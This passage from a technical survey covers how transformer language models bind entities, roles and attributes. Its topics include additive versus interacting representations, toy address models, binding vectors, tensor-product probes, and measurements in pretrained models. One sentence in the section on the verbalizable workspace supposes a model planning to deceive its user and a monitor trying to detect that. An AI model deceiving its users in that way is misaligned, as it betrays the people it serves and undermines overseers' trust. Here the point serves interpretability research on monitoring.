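The table is perfectly additive in the full name and the relation, because changing the relation always changes the score by 2. When the factors are instead the first name and the surname, the interaction share in either column is 100%, as it is for XOR. The MLPs have to produce this interaction before a subject head can copy its result to the end of the prompt.

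In a real model, the full name and the relation also interact. A subject head's attention sometimes depends on the relation, in which case the 3 would differ between the two columns. Mixed heads take information about the subject from the relation's tokens, where earlier layers have already combined the two. In Pythia 2.8B, relation heads made almost the same contribution for every subject, but preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is less true of larger models.

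## Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity

A model can recall Michael Jordan's sport because training stored it in the weights. When a fact appears only in the prompt, the model has to keep it in its internal vectors. Given the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", it should answer "London" when asked where Bob lives. But "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." contains the same words, so a sum with one vector per word would be identical for both texts. The model also has to record which city goes with which person, which is called the binding problem.

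Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed ways a network could keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Experiments on trained transformers have mostly found that they represent these pairings as sums of vectors, but the sums differ in what they contain and where the model stores them.

### A transformer that builds addresses

The workshop paper *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) and *Investigating Relational Composition*, a longer account by one of the researchers, describe a transformer small enough to trace from input to output. It has two layers with two heads each, 256-dimensional residual vectors, and no MLPs.

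The researchers trained it on 16 million artificial prompts. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each written as an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. It ends with a question, written as a relation, an entity and a question mark. In words, a shortened prompt would be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London, lives-in Bob?", and the answer would be "London". The question reverses the order of entity and relation so that the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of the same sequence and continuing it. After training, the model answered every test question correctly.

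The first layer collects each fact at its comma. Linear probes on head 0's output at the comma recovered the first entity and the relation with 100% accuracy, but could not recover the second entity at all. A probe on head 1's output recovered the second entity with 100% accuracy. The researchers call head 0's output the address and the second entity the payload. The model binds the two by storing them at the same position.

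Using two heads resembles additive matrix binding, Ax + By. If the same entity can come first in one fact and second in another, a different head, with its own matrix, copies it in each position. The relation can share a head with the first entity because no token is both an entity and a relation.

The second layer looks up the answer. By then, the vector at the question mark contains the entity and relation from the question. In every test prompt, and in both second-layer heads, the query from this position had a larger dot product with the key at the correct comma than with the key at any other comma. The average margin over the next-highest comma was about 103. Two heads that share 256 dimensions normally have 128 each. If the researchers measured the dot products before scaling, dividing by √128 leaves a margin of about 9, which gives the correct comma roughly 9,000 times the attention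 weight of the next-highest one. The payload stored at the correct comma then becomes the answer.

### How an additive address can pick out one fact

To find the right comma, the model has to match the entity and the relation together, because other facts may share one of them. An additive address has no interaction term, but the softmax can supply the AND. Suppose that a matching entity adds 5 to the attention score and a matching relation adds another 5. For the question of where Alice lives, three facts then receive these weights:

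| Fact | Entity | Relation | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris | 5 | 5 | 10 | 98.7% |
| Alice works in Rome | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Bob lives in London | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.7% |

The scores are additive in the two matches, but the weights are not.

A linear probe also identified the exact pair of entity and relation with 100% accuracy, but by the same reasoning, this doesn't require a separate feature for each pair. The probe computes a score for every pair and picks the highest. If each score is an entity score plus a relation score, the correct pair scores highest without any interaction between entity and relation in the vector.

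### How much of the additivity comes from the architecture

To test additivity directly, the researchers averaged the output of head 0 over all commas that had the same entity and relation, which gave 1,000 mean vectors. The sum of a common mean, one vector per entity, and one vector per relation explained 99.8% of the variance among these vectors. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted vectors averaged 0.9996 and never fell below 0.9921. With 100 entities and, presumably, ten relations, this formula has only 109 free vectors for 1,000 pairs.

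A first attention layer cannot build the alternative, a lookup table in which every entity-relation pair has its own unrelated vector, because none of its value vectors depends on both the entity and the relation. If a head attends only to these two tokens, its output lies on the line segment between their value vectors. The combination of entity and relation can affect only the output's position on that segment, through the attention weights.

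Most of the 99.8% therefore follows from the architecture, but we can also infer from it that training made the weights steady and selective. The 8,000 test prompts contain only about 50 examples of each pair, and the other facts in the prompt differ between examples. If head 0 attended much to those other facts, their value vectors would leave noise in the means that the additive formula could not explain. An untrained head would have this problem because it spreads its weight almost evenly over all earlier tokens, even though its output is additive on average. This noise and any competition between the entity and the relation for attention together account for at most the remaining 0.2%.

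### What moving an address shows

The architecture does not determine whether the second layer uses the address, so the researchers tested this by intervention. They took an address that matched the question and copied it to the comma of a different fact, leaving that fact's payload in place. The model then no longer clearly favoured either payload. Matching by address predicts this result, because two commas now fit the question equally well and share the attention.

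When the researchers also corrupted the address at the original comma, the answer flipped to the other fact's payload. That payload's score minus the original answer's score rose from −24.46 to +24.49 on average. The second layer therefore finds a fact by its address and copies whatever payload is stored with it.

These interventions don't test additivity, because they patch whole vectors. One could test it by replacing every address with the sum of its mean, entity vector and relation vector, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. It probably would, since the interaction is only 0.2% and the margins in the attention scores are so large.

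### Sparse autoencoders on the address model

The researchers also trained two SAEs, each with 1,024 dictionary entries, about eight of them active at a time. They trained one on the output of head 0 and the other on the residual stream after the first layer, which also contains the payload. Both SAEs explained more than 99% of the variance in their inputs.

For each entity, relation or pair, the researchers then looked for the single dictionary entry that identified it best. They scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of an entry's activations that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases in which the entry is active).

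| Variable | Vectors | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First entity | Output of head 0 | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of head 0 | 0.778 |
| Second entity | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| First entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

A linear probe read the joint address from the same residual stream vectors with 100% accuracy. The researchers connect the low F1 with dark matter, Wattenberg and Viégas's term for relational information that a model contains but feature-finding methods miss. The researchers say their own result is not a full example of it.

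The score of 0.195 for pairs is only weak evidence that the SAE missed something, because an ideal dictionary for an additive address would score about as low. That dictionary would have one entry per entity and one per relation, but none for pairs. Its entry for Alice would activate on every case of "Alice lives in", but with ten equally common relations, only a tenth of its activations would be for that pair. The entry's F1 for the pair would be 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18. The score of 0.585 for single entities is stronger evidence, because each entity has its own term in the address, so an ideal dictionary would score 1.

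### Storing order in the size of a vector

In the address model, different heads carry the two entities of a fact to the comma. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes another attention-only transformer, which must compress an ordered pair of tokens into one vector and then copy the pair. The model distinguishes the first token from the second by how much of each it adds to the vector.

For example, if "Alice" has the value vector (1, 0), "Bob" has the value vector (0, 1), and the head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token and 0.3 to the second, then the output is (0.7, 0.3) for "Alice Bob" and (0.3, 0.7) for "Bob Alice". Both outputs contain the same two features, so only the sizes of the features reveal the order. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first identifies it, giving 0.4 for "Alice Bob" and −0.4 for "Bob Alice".

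With constant weights, this scheme would be exactly additive in the first and second tokens, as a special case of Ax + By in which A and B are multiples of the same matrix. But the two roles would then share the same directions, whereas the usual argument for matrix binding relies on their directions being nearly orthogonal.

The scheme also depends on the lengths of the value vectors, because a source token's contribution depends on the length of its transformed vector as well as on its attention weight (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). If Bob's value vector were (0, 3), "Alice Bob" would become (0.7, 0.9), and the same subtraction would give the wrong order. The model therefore has to keep the lengths similar or adjust the attention weights to the tokens.

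The attention weights evidently do vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on this model. In one SAE, the activation of a single dictionary entry had a correlation of 0.807 with the attention weight on the first input minus the weight on the second. For 98% of the entries, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. The 0.807 correlation is possible only if the difference in attention changes across examples. The vector is then not exactly additive in the two tokens, because the share of one depends on the other.

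The size of the entry's activation also affects the output. When the researchers rescaled it, the model swapped the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the entry was active. An analysis that records only whether an entry is on or off would miss this effect.

*Order by Scale* presents the result as a challenge to the view that features are binary and independent, but the evidence so far comes from one restricted toy task. The address model has the same kind of architecture but a different task, and it separates its entities by attention head. Attention can support either scheme, so finding one in a small model does not show which one a large model uses.

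### Binding vectors in pretrained models

The best-known evidence from pretrained models comes from an older paper, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied the Pythia and LLaMA families. It mainly used texts that say which country's capital each of two people lives in, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives.

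They proposed that the model attaches a tag to each name and each country, and that a name and a country which belong together get matching tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. In the simplest version, the model adds the tags:

vector for a name = f(name) + b(pair number)

vector for a country = g(country) + c(pair number)

The tags b and c are called binding vectors. Each formula is an additive representation whose factors are the item and the number of the pair it belongs to.

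To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples. They then added the difference to the vectors at one item and subtracted it from those at the other, which should exchange the two tags while leaving the items alone. In LLaMA-30B, this had the following effect on how often the model gave the answer that matches the text:

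| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one kind of tag reversed the answers, and swapping both kinds restored them. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The same difference vector worked for many names and countries, so this experiment, unlike copying a whole address, directly tests whether the representation is additive in ways that affect the answers. It does not measure how much interaction remains in directions that don't affect the later computation.

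The tags are not just positions. The models use position only when they compute attention scores, so Feng and Steinhardt could make the vectors of the two people appear at each other's positions, and the answers hardly changed. LLaMA can leave the name and the country at separate positions and link them by their tags, whereas the address model links an address to its payload by storing both at one comma.

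Feng and Steinhardt also made new tags by combining existing ones in different proportions. The new tags worked as long as those of the two pairs were far enough apart. When they were too close, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers speculate that attention heads compare the tags, since an attention score is a kind of dot product.

Tags from one kind of text also worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people and three countries. Accuracy was 88% with tags from other texts of the same kind, 80% with tags from sentences about who likes which fruit, and 71% with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Exchanging tags was more reliable in larger models.

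A multiple-choice task was an exception. The prompt assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative" before showing a film review. Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model, and copied vectors from a prompt with the opposite assignment. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option word and the whitespace after it was enough to change the model's answer, even though those tokens were the same in both prompts. If these vectors had contained only the option and a pair number, copying them would have changed nothing. They evidently contained the letter itself, so the model had bound the letter directly to the option.

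### Whole sentences in one vector

A model can also collect several items and their roles in a single vector. Zhang and McCoy tested this with sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted a linearly transformed tensor product with three roles (subject, verb and object) to the models' sentence vectors. It explained more than 90% of the variance for three models that produce sentence embeddings. For Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, which predict text, they used the vector at the full stop. The tensor product explained more than 60% of the variance in these vectors. They suggest the fit is looser because training has not optimised the full-stop vector to represent the sentence.

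Every sentence has the same three roles, so the tensor product reduces to one matrix per role, and these fits are additive in the subject, verb and object. They therefore support additivity, but not tensor products in particular. Each combination of subject, verb and object occurs in only one sentence, so there is no variation between texts to average out. The variance the formula leaves unexplained in the language models, up to 40%, is therefore due to interaction or imperfect fitting.

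McCoy and colleagues fitted such formulas to seven language models and replaced the original vectors with the ones the formulas produced. The models' behaviour changed little. The most detailed analysis, on GPT-OSS-20B, covered tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

They also moved items between roles. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another test, they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

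These tests are evidence against a scheme in which "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" are two unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues consider this scheme unlikely anyway, because the model would have to learn a separate vector for every word in every role. But additive matrix binding also passes both tests.

### A tensor product probe for Othello

A tensor product makes a distinct prediction when there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied such a case in the eight-layer transformer that others had trained on Othello games. Each of the 64 squares is a role with one of three fillers: the current player's piece, an opponent's piece, or nothing.

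An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and filler. The tensor product probe instead learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each filler. It turns the model's internal vector h into a matrix B(h) and scores each combination as

rᵀ B(h) f

With 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the fillers, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size by ordinary matrix factorisation gave 85% accuracy. The tensor product therefore captures the structure of the linear probe's directions well.

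Accuracy alone does not show that the transformer has this structure. As a control, the researchers replaced its vectors with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and filler its own random vector, then added up the 64 that described the board. The random vectors have no shared square or filler components, but a tensor product probe trained on the sums also reached 99% accuracy.

The learned square vectors are better evidence. For the real transformer, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board, far more than in the control. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random code and only 3% when the probe was trained on boards with random contents.

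The researchers also used the probe to change the contents of individual squares in the transformer's internal vectors. The predicted legal moves then matched the altered board almost perfectly. But edits based on the linear probe worked about as well, and the researchers chose the edit strength separately for each test case. They found that the separate linear directions for the board have a common structure, which a list of directions leaves out. They don't claim that the transformer computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

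### Roles outside the readable subspace

Where researchers look for a binding also matters. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of the residual stream called the verbalizable workspace. Its directions correspond to words in the vocabulary, and moving the model's vector along one of them tends to raise that word's score in the output. A monitor could therefore use these directions to read what a model is representing, but it would have to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, even though both situations involve the same words.

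The researchers constructed 600 sets of four sentences. In each set, the same person acts in two sentences and is acted on in the other two, and comes first in one sentence of each kind:

- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

Word order therefore does not reveal who acted. Linear probes had to identify who acted from the vector at the end of the sentence, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

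| Vectors given to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Residual stream without the workspace part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models represent who did what, but almost entirely outside the workspace. Even nonlinear probes recovered this information no better from the workspace than from the random subspace. The representation in the workspace resembles the sum x + y, which identifies the participants but not their roles.

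This is compatible with the structure McCoy and colleagues found, because they analysed whole vectors. Probes trained on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, did not work at the end of sentences about other pairs, which looks more like a conflict. Even with the full residual stream, their accuracy was 28%, below chance.

Matrix binding predicts that such a probe will not transfer. If the vector contains A times the person who acts plus B times the person acted on, exchanging doctor and nurse changes it by (A − B)(doctor − nurse). For driver and passenger, the change is (A − B)(driver − passenger), which can point in an unrelated direction. The model can therefore use the same two matrices for every pair without a single direction that means "the first-named person acted". This does not explain why accuracy fell so far below 50%, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their probing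 set-up.

A tag for "acts" or "is acted on" at the person's token should transfer between pairs, as Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors transferred between tasks. Here a probe on the full residual stream reached only 59% to 64% accuracy. However, a token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so the vector at "doctor" is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". If the other sentence types work the same way, no probe could exceed about 75% at this position. The result therefore fits a weak shared tag, far less clean than the additive tags for pair numbers. Those tags also record something different, since a pair number doesn't indicate who acted.

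In the two Gemma models, pushing vectors along a role direction in the workspace changed which person the model named as acting. But it changed the difference between sentences with opposite roles no more than pushing along a direction for someone who was not in the sentence. This is only weak evidence that the workspace plays no part in binding, because a separate check of whether the edits were strong enough failed in all three models.

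In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on who acted from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions did almost no damage. The model could still match the participants to professional cues 92% of the time, so it had not simply lost track of who was in the sentence. The other two models showed no comparable damage specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three with instruction tuning, but it is also larger than the other Gemma model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

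## How additive pretrained models are when measured

Feng and Steinhardt showed by exchanging tags that a language model's answers can follow an additive formula, but they did not show how much of the vectors the formula leaves out. Two studies from October 2026 measured this in ordinary pretrained models. Zhang and Marin-Llobet found that two timers combine almost additively, while Houghton and colleagues found a substantial interaction between words and their grammatical classes.

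### Two timers in a bilingual text

One timer counts the sentences since the text last switched between English and German, and the other counts the sentences since it last changed topic. Zhang and Marin-Llobet built 100 documents of 48 short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright" and "Der Fluss ist breit". The language changes every three sentences and the topic (house or field) every four, so all combinations of timer values occur equally often. Nothing in the text marks a change, so the models can only infer the timers from the sentences.

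The researchers left out the topic timer's fourth value, leaving a three-by-three grid with about 400 sentences per combination. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence, at the middle layer of ten models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. Linear probes predicted the language timer with 84–96% accuracy but the topic timer with only 40–53%, where guessing gives 33%.

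The interaction share averaged 10.1%, compared with 5.2% from noise alone. It ranged from 5.2% in SmolLM2-1.7B, where the noise level was 2.9%, to 16.8% in Pythia 1.4B, where the noise level was 11.2%. In every model, the share exceeded the noise level by two to seven percentage points. In seven of the ten models, the additive formula predicted the means from unseen documents better than nine free means did, and in the other three it was less than one percentage point worse.

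The timers also differ in a way that is not visible in the total. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared each step of one timer, such as the change from 0 to 1, at different values of the other. The language timer's steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 across values of the topic timer, almost as high as the 0.89 between two halves of the documents. For the topic timer, the figures were 0.33 and 0.59. The direction of a topic step therefore seems to depend on the language timer. This dependence has little effect on the interaction share, presumably because the stronger language timer accounts for most of the variance.

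Model size had no consistent effect on the interaction share, which stayed between 12% and 16% across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Timers lengthened to 51 values took only about four dimensions each. Removing a timer's own subspace still eliminated about 85% of the probe's performance, but removing the other timer's subspace eliminated 4.9%, up from 0.15% with three values. In human-written dialogues, with timers for a common type of utterance and for expressions of emotion, removing a timer's own plane lowered accuracy by 30 points, and removing the other plane lowered it by four.

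### What the timers have in common

The two timers' planes overlap even though the model can lose one timer and keep the other. Much of the overlap comes from a single direction. A probe for the language timer that uses only this direction achieves 47% of the above-chance accuracy it achieves with the whole plane. Without this direction, the remaining directions were 78° apart, close to the 80° between unrelated planes.

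They found a similar pattern with six kinds of event, including speaker tags and punctuation. One plane fitted to all six retained 78.5% of the signal in the planes fitted to each kind separately, although each kind also had directions of its own. The models therefore seem to have a general signal for how recently something changed.

The angle also depends on the scale of each dimension. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet rescaled the space so that sentences with the same timer value varied equally in all directions, the planes were no more aligned than unrelated ones.

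### Words as nouns and verbs

Many English words, such as "walk", can be nouns or verbs. Houghton and colleagues took 41,095 grammatically annotated sentences and selected 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. They also selected 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They compared three Pythia models with three OPT-BabyLM models, which were trained on a much smaller corpus of the kind of language children encounter.

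At the embedding layer, the interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation among the means. This is unsurprising, because a word's vector contains no context there. The interaction then grew with depth. In the last layer, it was larger for nouns and verbs than for subjects and objects:

| Model | Noun/verb: class | Noun/verb: interaction | Subject/object: class | Subject/object: interaction |
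|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 6.9% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| BabyLM 350M | 6.4% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 4.9% | 10.8% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 7.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 9.5% | 24.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8.4% | 24.6% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

The rest of the variation comes from the words themselves. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the BabyLM models, while model size within a family made little difference. The Pythia models were trained on about a hundred times as much text, but the families also differ in architecture and in the kind of text, so the cause is unclear.

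The interaction between word and class is small compared with the differences between words, but it is larger than the noun/verb effect in every model. When "walk" changes from noun to verb, its vector moves by a shift common to all the words plus a shift specific to "walk". In Pythia 1.4B, the common shift makes up 8.4 / (8.4 + 24.6), or 25%, of the average squared length of the change. Adding the average noun-to-verb difference to a noun's vector would therefore miss most of the change. When a word changes between subject and object, the common shift makes up 45%.

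In natural text, unlike in the timer documents, the averages can contain an interaction between word and class even if each vector is simply a word part plus a part from the preceding context. This would happen if, for example, "walk" as a noun usually followed "a", while "work" as a noun often followed "at".

To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a token's vector from the previous token's vector, using words outside the study, and calculated the interaction this map would produce. The predicted interaction explained only 8% to 21% of the actual interaction in the last layer, and a small neural network did hardly better. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on how the model processes the particular word. However, the test covers only information in the previous token's vector, and attention can also copy information from earlier tokens.

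The interaction also partly shares directions with the separate effects. For nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of its squared length lay in the subspace spanned by the word and class vectors, about four to ten times the share expected by chance. Deleting a subspace to remove all of the interaction would therefore also damage the additive part. The word vectors were almost orthogonal to the class direction, with an overlap below 1%.

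### Interactions from additive data

An interaction can arise even if the data contain none, as in many of the small ReLU networks that Houghton and colleagues trained on artificial languages. A ReLU neuron introduces one when, for example, it activates for a word form combined with one class but not for the same form combined with another. The output matrix can give no weight to this interaction or cancel it across neurons, so removing it would do little to reduce the training loss.

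In the widest networks, the median share is about 0.6%, far below the 10% to 25% for nouns and verbs in language models. This makes it less likely that the interaction in language models is only a by-product of nonlinear neurons, but the comparison is limited because a transformer has many more nonlinear steps than a network with one hidden layer.

When the language contained an interaction, narrow layers represented only part of it, and wider layers represented more. An unrestricted interaction in these languages needs 177 dimensions, but the narrowest networks had only eight hidden neurons. A representation can therefore be nearly additive because the layer is too narrow to represent the interaction.

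### Compounds and phrases

Tests on embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search, usually compare the vector for a phrase with the vectors the same model gives to the phrase's parts on their own. This is stricter than testing for additivity, which allows a word's contribution inside a phrase to differ from its vector alone, as long as that contribution is consistent.

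Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They predicted each compound's vector from the vectors u and v of its two parts in several ways. The average cosine similarity between prediction and true vector was:

| Method | Google | Mistral | OpenAI Large | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, u + v | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
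| Ridge regression on u and v | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Small MLP | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.61 |

Plain addition worked surprisingly well for a method with no parameters to fit, and weighting the two words differently barely changed the result. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, did better. It has the form of additive matrix binding, Au + Bv, so its advantage suggests that each word contributes a transformed version of its own vector, though it also has more than a million adjustable weights.

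The MLP's lower scores are weak evidence against nonlinear composition. Its second hidden layer has only 128 neurons, so its predictions for OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional vectors can vary in at most 128 dimensions, a limit the regression doesn't have.

A high cosine similarity can mislead, as BERT shows. Addition scored higher for BERT than for any other model, but random pairs of compounds also had very similar BERT vectors. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of addition's scores with the distribution for random pairs. On a measure that is zero when the two are identical, addition scored 0.29 for BERT and about 0.82 for the other models. This shows that the predictions beat chance in the newer models, but it doesn't measure the interaction. Cosine similarity also includes the mean common to all vectors, which the interaction share leaves out.

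The method also worked for invented compounds, such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, addition scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on real compounds. Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture, not training. But the result only shows that addition can work for a compound the model hasn't seen. Training could still have taught the model a general way to combine words. An invented word also reaches the model in pieces, which may make its vector more like a sum.

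Phrases gave similar results. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was, and closer than the vector for "ball is red-colored" was.

### Sentence embeddings before and after training

Guo and colleagues predicted the average vectors of sentences from the concepts those sentences mention, leaving out one combination at a time. Their 2,458 sentences contained 90 combinations of 47 concepts. They examined each layer of SBERT, a version of BERT trained to produce sentence vectors, and examined BERT at different stages of training.

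They report that additivity in SBERT increases with depth and then drops abruptly at the last layer, where the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine similarity with randomly reassigned concepts also falls there, from 0.83 to 0.49, because vectors in the last layer are less alike. A fairer comparison divides the error, one minus the cosine similarity, by the error with reassigned concepts. The last column of this table shows how often the true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance.

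| Vectors | Cosine similarity | With reassigned concepts | Relative error | Among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, embedding layer | 0.889 | 0.781 | 51% | 59% |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 35% | 66% |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 34% | 62% |
| SBERT, last layer | 0.776 | 0.487 | 44% | 59% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 98% | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 53% | 55% |
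| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 51% | 48% |

By this measure, additivity still peaks in SBERT's later layers, but the drop at the end is moderate.

The combination can be identified about as well from the embedding layer as from the last layer. SBERT's sentence vector is the average of its token vectors, so at the embedding layer it is additive in the tokens by construction. Sentences that mention a theatre name tend to contain similar tokens, so the concepts are approximately additive too.

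Some of BERT's additivity is present before training, although Guo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that it emerges from training. The cosine similarities support their interpretation, because before training, real and reassigned concepts give almost the same value. But even for the untrained model, the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 44% of the time. The untrained model's vectors are all so similar that cosine similarity barely reflects the differences between them, yet those differences are partly additive. An untrained transformer has nearly equal attention weights, so it mostly averages its inputs. Training makes the differences between the vectors larger.

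### Does generalisation require additivity?

These measurements don't explain why a trained model would keep an additive representation. Uselis and colleagues argue that a model needs one to generalise to new combinations of concepts. They study models whose vectors are fed to a linear classifier, such as CLIP, which matches images with texts. If a user asks such a model whether a photo contains a person, the answer should be right even when the person is sitting on a cat.

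Their theorem requires that probes classify every combination correctly and that probes trained on different permitted sets of combinations give the same probabilities. Its conclusion depends mainly on the second condition, which they call stability.

Suppose two factors, a and b, each take the value 0 or 1. Let z₀₀ be the vector for a = 0 and b = 0, z₀₁ the vector for a = 0 and b = 1, and so on. We train a probe for a on any three of the four vectors. Gradient descent approaches the probe with the widest margin, whose weights point along the shortest line connecting the two classes.

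1. If the training set is z₀₀, z₀₁ and z₁₀, this line runs from z₁₀ to the nearest point on the segment between z₀₀ and z₀₁.
2. Replacing z₁₀ by z₁₁ must leave the probe unchanged, so the line keeps its length and direction. One end moves from z₁₀ to z₁₁, and the other end makes the same movement without leaving the segment. The step from z₁₀ to z₁₁ is therefore parallel to the step from z₀₀ to z₀₁, and no longer.
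3. The two training sets with only one vector for a = 0 imply the reverse, so the steps are equally long. They also point the same way, because one probe has to read b from both. The four vectors therefore form a parallelogram, which makes them additive.
4. In step 2, the end of the line had to travel the whole segment. The point nearest to z₁₀ is therefore z₀₀, and the point nearest to z₁₁ is z₀₁. In a parallelogram, both can be true only if the corners are right angles, so the two factors are orthogonal.

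Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear probes for k factors need at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. For example, three two-valued factors have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few.

The conclusion depends on the stability condition, since accurate linear probes alone do not require additive vectors. When the training set changes, a real model only needs to keep ranking the right answer first, and its exact probabilities can change. The argument also assumes a linear readout. Inside a transformer, a nonlinear MLP takes the vectors as input, so it doesn't follow that intermediate layers must be additive.

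Uselis and colleagues then tested three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, on pictures that vary in up to seven factors, such as shape, colour and position. The models only partly satisfied the conditions. A sum of one vector per factor value explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions belonging to different factors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

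Models with more additive vectors also generalised better. When probes were trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on other combinations, accuracy rose with the share of variance the sum explained. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that additivity causes the generalisation, because a better model might represent each factor more clearly, which would improve both measures.

The timers' planes overlap, which appears to conflict with the orthogonality requirement. But Zhang and Marin-Llobet trained their probes on all nine combinations, so they didn't test how well a probe would transfer to a combination left out of training.

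### Why the shares differ

If every combination had its own unrelated vector, the interaction share would be about 50% for the three-by-three timer grid, for 78 words in two classes and for 49 words in two roles, so the shares for timers and grammatical classes are comparable in this respect. In Pythia 1.4B, which both October studies include, the interaction share for timers was about six percentage points above the noise level, while the noise-corrected share for nouns and verbs was about 25%. The noise corrections differ, but they don't explain the gap.

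Interaction sizes vary with the factors measured. Whether the language is about to change has nothing to do with when the topic last changed, so a model gains little from representing the two timers jointly. An interaction is useful between a word and its class, because "watch" as a noun is a timepiece, and its meaning as a verb can't be inferred from verbs in general. Whether a noun is a subject or an object affects its meaning much less, and that interaction was smaller. Yan and colleagues also measured small interaction shares between task and current token.

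The timer vectors come from the middle of each model, while the figures for nouns and verbs come from the end, after the interaction has grown through all the layers. Layer depth could therefore explain part of the difference.

Both studies average over many texts before looking for interactions, which can hide them. Suppose three factors a, b and c are each +1 or −1, and one coordinate of the vector is their product abc. Averaged over both values of c, this coordinate is zero for every combination of a and b, so an analysis of a and b alone finds no interaction.

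In the timer documents, c could be the current language. If the timers interacted in opposite ways in English and German, averaging over the two languages would cancel the interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) analyses three factors together, splitting each vector into a mean, a term for each factor, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

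Averaging also removes most of the variation between individual tokens. In the last layers that Houghton and colleagues studied, the word explained 19% to 38% of this variation, the class 1% to 3%, and the interaction between them 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% depended on the particular context.

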